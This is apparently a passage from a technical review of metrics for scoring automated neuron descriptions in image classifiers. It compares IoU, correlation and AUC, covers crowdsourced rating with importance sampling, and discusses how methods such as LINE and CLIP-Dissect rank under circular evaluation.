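- the source of c, such as annotators, crowd workers, a model, or the prompts used to generate the images
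- whether each entry stands for a whole image or for one pixel
- the images themselves, which should not be those used to write the description

Ratings of top-activating images fit this form as well. If A is the set of images that strongly activate the neuron and C is the set that the description fits, these ratings measure the share

|A ∩ C| / |A|.

A word that is true of every image gets a perfect score, whatever the neuron responds to. If C contains all the images, then A ∩ C is A, and the share is |A|/|A| = 1. "Depictions", the dummy description that matched human descriptions better than real methods did, would therefore score 1 for every neuron. Raters may mark down such a word because it sounds vague, but the top-activating images contain no evidence against it.

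Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds only to pets.

| Description | Share of active images that fit | Share of fitting images that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One possible score is the share of the images activating a neuron that fit the description, but it can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". Another is the share of the images fitting the description that activate the neuron, which gives "dog", "cat" and "pet" the same perfect score. Only IoU scores "pet" above the others.

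The researchers call the first share recall and the second precision. Studies that treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap the two names, so a reported "precision" may be either share.

### Removing and adding labels

The pet example suggests a general test for scores, which is to damage a neuron's correct labels and check that the score falls. In the missing-labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues delete each positive label with a probability of one half to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add positive labels to random images until there are about twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad.

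A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 1 on the 50 images of one class and 0 on the other 49,950 images.

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that fit (recall) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Share of fitting images that are active (precision) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
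| Difference in average activation | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With half the labels missing, 25 images that activate the neuron count as not having the concept. They are such a small part of the 49,975 images counted this way that the AUC hardly changes. IoU and correlation fall substantially under both kinds of damage.

The researchers ran both tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated ideal neurons. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every test. These are the results for real neurons.

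| Score | Fell with labels missing | Fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | no |
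| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Correlation on top and random images | 88% | 60% | no |

F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Cosine similarity passes the tests, but Oikarinen and colleagues have reservations about it because it changes when every activation rises by the same amount.

Rare concepts cause most of the failures. For ideal neurons that are active on more than 10% of images, every score except recall passes the extra-labels test. Many real neurons are active far less often, and SAE features are trained to activate rarely. Replacing the random extra labels with those of a real broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", gave nearly identical results.

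The last row of the table covers a common way to save money, which is to take half the images from the neuron's strongest activations and half at random instead of sampling evenly. This makes correlation behave more like recall, so it no longer reliably detects descriptions that are too broad. OpenAI's study of language-model neurons used such a sample. Chiaburu and colleagues also used one to test SAE features, so their scores for vague concepts may be too high.

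Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also took neurons whose correct descriptions are known, scored each neuron against every candidate description, and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, CoSy's form of AUC 0.76, the mean activation difference 0.70 and recall 0.67. Precision reached 0.80 even though it fails the missing-labels test. This is probably because most of the wrong candidates are simply other classes, and few are descriptions that are too narrow.

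### What this means for generated images

CoSy has missing labels by design, because some control photographs show the concept but count as lacking it. If CoSy used correlation or IoU, a neuron that detects dogs well would score lower for responding to dogs in the control photographs. Missing labels barely change AUC and MAD scores, so these metrics suit this kind of data.

The same insensitivity means CoSy can't reliably detect a description that is too narrow, such as "pug" for a neuron that responds to all dogs.

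Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated images with real ones. The generated images can show how often the described concept activates the neuron, and raters can judge how many of the strongly activating photographs fit the description. The two results together give an F1 score. Alternatively, another model could check every image for the concept, including the control photographs.

### Measuring correlation with human raters

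Correlation did best in these tests, but measuring it with human labels is expensive. People have to judge whether the description fits each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With three raters per image at $0.004 per judgment, that costs $600 for one description. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues found a way to estimate the correlation for $0.72.

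A small random sample doesn't work because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a concept, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none of them. The researchers instead used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The probability of choosing image x is

q(x) ∝ |ā(x) · c̄(x) + 0.001|,

where ā(x) is the neuron's activation and c̄(x) is SigLIP's estimate of whether the description fits. Both are measured in standard deviations from their average. An image that both activates the neuron strongly and seems to fit the description is therefore much more likely to appear. If the method picks an image 20 times as often as even sampling would, that image counts for only a twentieth as much in the final estimate. This removes most of the distortion, and SigLIP's mistakes mainly make the estimate less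 precise. In the researchers' tests, importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy.

### Correcting for raters' mistakes

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave the wrong answer in about 13% of cases. At that error rate, false positive labels far outnumber correct ones when a concept is rare. If one worker judged all 50,000 images and 50 of them showed the concept, the worker would produce about 44 correct positive labels and 6,500 false ones.

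The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine each image's ratings with a prior, the probability that the concept was there before anyone rated the image. If m raters judge the image and k of them say yes, the probability afterwards is

P = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ],

where π is the prior and η is the error rate of 0.13. They tried two kinds of prior. One was 0.01 for every image, and the other was SigLIP's estimate for that image, limited to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. With two raters, the formula gives the following probabilities.

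| Prior | Both say yes | One says yes | Both say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.96 |

When the raters disagree, their votes cancel out and the SigLIP prior determines the result. If the prior is strong enough, it can even override two raters who agree. SigLIP may be more reliable than a hurried worker, so this isn't necessarily wrong, but results with this prior are no longer purely human judgments.

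With SigLIP's estimates as the prior, the researchers needed about a fifth as many ratings to reach the same accuracy. The fixed prior did only about as well as a majority vote. Together, the two savings cut the cost by a factor of about 150. The whole study cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 for equal accuracy with simpler methods. Having three people label every image for all 1,000 descriptions would have cost about $600,000.

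In a trial on Mechanical Turk, the chosen design of 90 images and two raters gave estimates with a typical error of 16% of the true correlation when using the fixed prior and 12% when using SigLIP's. The trial used only five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", so errors are probably larger for vaguer descriptions.

### Five methods compared

Oikarinen and colleagues first used SigLIP to predict activations from the descriptions produced by many methods, then chose five methods for human evaluation. Each method described 100 random neurons in a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. Linear Explanations (the weighted-sum method) and INVERT could use only one concept per neuron. Describe-and-Dissect ran with Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and MAIA with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4V. The table shows average correlations.

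| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. With the fixed prior, its lead over the runner-up was 0.021 on ResNet-50 and 0.028 on ViT-B/16. The standard errors of the individual averages are between 0.011 and 0.018, so neither lead is conclusive alone. Because it led in every column, its advantage is probably real but small.

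Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, the two methods that rely on large language models, did no better than CLIP-Dissect overall, although they can write much more detailed descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because both methods concentrate on strong activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. Linear Explanations is the only one of the five methods designed to predict the whole range of activations. This gives it an advantage in this test, since correlation measures how well a description predicts that whole range.

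The study covers only late layers of ImageNet classifiers. The researchers expect language-model methods might do better on SAE features, where the strongest activations may be more representative. They also note that untrained raters may favor simple descriptions over correct ones that require expert knowledge.

### One comparison, three rankings

*LINE* scores four methods on 100 neurons from each of six networks. It uses CoSy's AUC and MAD, and adds correlation because neither AUC nor MAD passes both label tests. SigLIP measures how well each description fits the real photographs. These are the averages over all six networks.

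| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE ranks first overall on every score, but the order of the other methods depends on the score. Describe-and-Dissect is last by AUC, third by MAD and a close second by correlation. On the two networks trained on Places, Describe-and-Dissect has the highest correlation, with 0.064 against LINE's 0.051 in ResNet-18 and 0.057 against 0.036 in ResNet-50.

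The original table prints correlations in units of 0.1, so LINE's entry of 0.47 means 0.047. With a correlation of 0.047, the descriptions explain about 0.2% of the variance in a neuron's activations. A reader who misses the unit would think they predict activations fairly well.

A low correlation doesn't always mean that a label is wrong, however. If the labels are simply yes or no, the correlation is

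r = Δ√(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of images with the concept, and Δ is how much more those images activate the neuron on average, in standard deviations. Suppose that a neuron responds to all dogs and most strongly to pugs. Pugs make up 0.1% of the ImageNet validation images, and all the dog breeds together make up 11.8%.

| Label | Share of images | Δ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| pug | 0.1% | 4 | 0.13 |
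| dog | 11.8% | 1 | 0.32 |

The values of Δ are invented. A score based on the difference in activation, like MAD, would be higher for "pug", while correlation is higher for "dog". By the same formula, a label for a single ImageNet class with a correlation of 0.047 would have a Δ of about 1.5. Such a label names something that activates the neuron, but it accounts for almost none of what the neuron does on other images.

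### The bug and the word lists

Zaigrajew and colleagues report a bug in how Describe-and-Dissect's code crops images for vision transformers. Two of the six networks are transformers, and Describe-and-Dissect's AUCs on them are only 0.64 and 0.62. Given its results on the other networks, they don't expect that fixing the bug would raise its scores to LINE's level.

That is reasonable for AUC. In the four ResNets, which the bug doesn't affect, LINE averages 0.95 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.83, still the lowest of the four methods. But by correlation, the two are practically tied in the ResNets, with averages of 0.056 for LINE and 0.058 for Describe-and-Dissect, so LINE's overall lead on this score comes from the transformers. Describe-and-Dissect also came last on ViT-B/16 in the crowdsourced study, though it isn't clear whether the same bug was responsible.

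The choice of word lists also matters. Kopf and colleagues added the class names of each network's training dataset to CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the methods' default lists, without such additions. The table compares the two studies' AUCs for the same layer of two networks.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect, CoSy study | CLIP-Dissect, LINE study | INVERT, CoSy study | INVERT, LINE study | LINE |
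|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50, Places | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

LINE would be only 0.01 ahead of INVERT's older score in one network and level with it in the other. The studies used different randomly chosen neurons, which may explain part of the difference. The shorter word list probably doesn't explain INVERT's drop on the ImageNet network, because INVERT's default list already consists of ImageNet classes.

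Correlations differ even more between studies. CLIP-Dissect averages 0.033 on the ImageNet ResNet-50 in *LINE* but 0.190 in the automated part of the crowdsourced study, although both use SigLIP and the same layer. A correlation from one study therefore can't serve as a benchmark for another. The gap may come from how each study turns SigLIP's output into predictions. For images that don't show the concept, raw similarity scores vary a lot, while calibrated probabilities stay close to zero.

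Scores also depend on how many concepts a description can include. In *LINE*, INVERT's average correlation rises from 0.024 with one concept to 0.051 with three, which is slightly above LINE's result with a single label.

### When the same model writes and grades

An evaluation is circular if the same model, or a closely related one, is used in both writing and scoring the descriptions. LINE searches for concepts whose Stable Diffusion XL images strongly activate the neuron, and CoSy then scores the chosen concept on images from the same generator. If the generator always draws "weightlifting" in a gym, a neuron that responds to gyms will appear to respond to weightlifting in both the search and the test.

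The simplest remedy for this circularity is to use one image generator for the search and another for the test. When LINE searches with FLUX and is tested with Stable Diffusion XL, its AUC drops by 0.02 and its MAD falls from 3.71 to 3.41. Circularity may therefore account for about a fifth of LINE's AUC lead over the older methods and a third of its MAD lead. These shares could be underestimates, because different generators are trained on similar captioned images and may have the same tendencies, such as drawing weightlifters in gyms.

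Scoring on real photographs avoids generators. The two versions of LINE have nearly equal correlations on this test, which suggests that LINE finds equally good labels with FLUX and that the drop on CoSy comes from the mismatch between generators. But a model still has to judge whether each description fits each photograph. Using SigLIP for this favors Linear Explanations, whose lead over the version based on human labels shrank by about half when CLIP was used instead.

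Human ratings are the most independent check on a model's scores. In the SigLIP-scored comparison, the correlation for Linear Explanations was 27% higher than the runner-up's on ResNet-50 and 61% higher on ViT-B/16. With human ratings and the fixed prior, its lead shrank to 13% and 23%. Raters' mistakes may explain some of this drop, but one would also expect it if SigLIP's scores were biased toward descriptions produced using SigLIP.

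On ResNet-50, the ranking below first place also changed. Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth under SigLIP to second with the fixed prior, ahead of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Oikarinen and colleagues write that the order of the methods remained stable, which is true for ViT-B/16 but not for ResNet-50.

Even these ratings are not fully independent of SigLIP, which helped determine the images that people saw and the five methods in the study. The sampling weights largely correct for the choice of images, but nothing corrects for the choice of methods. MILAN and Network Dissection scored poorly with SigLIP as the judge, so the study's human raters never saw their descriptions.

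An evaluation can also be circular because a method optimizes something close to the score it is judged by, rather than because the method and the evaluation share a model. INVERT maximizes AUC, LINE maximizes average activation on generated images, and Linear Explanations fits its weights to predict activations on photographs. Each does well on the score closest to what it optimizes, and changing the generator or the judge doesn't remove that advantage. CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect don't directly maximize any of these scores, so this objection applies less to their results.
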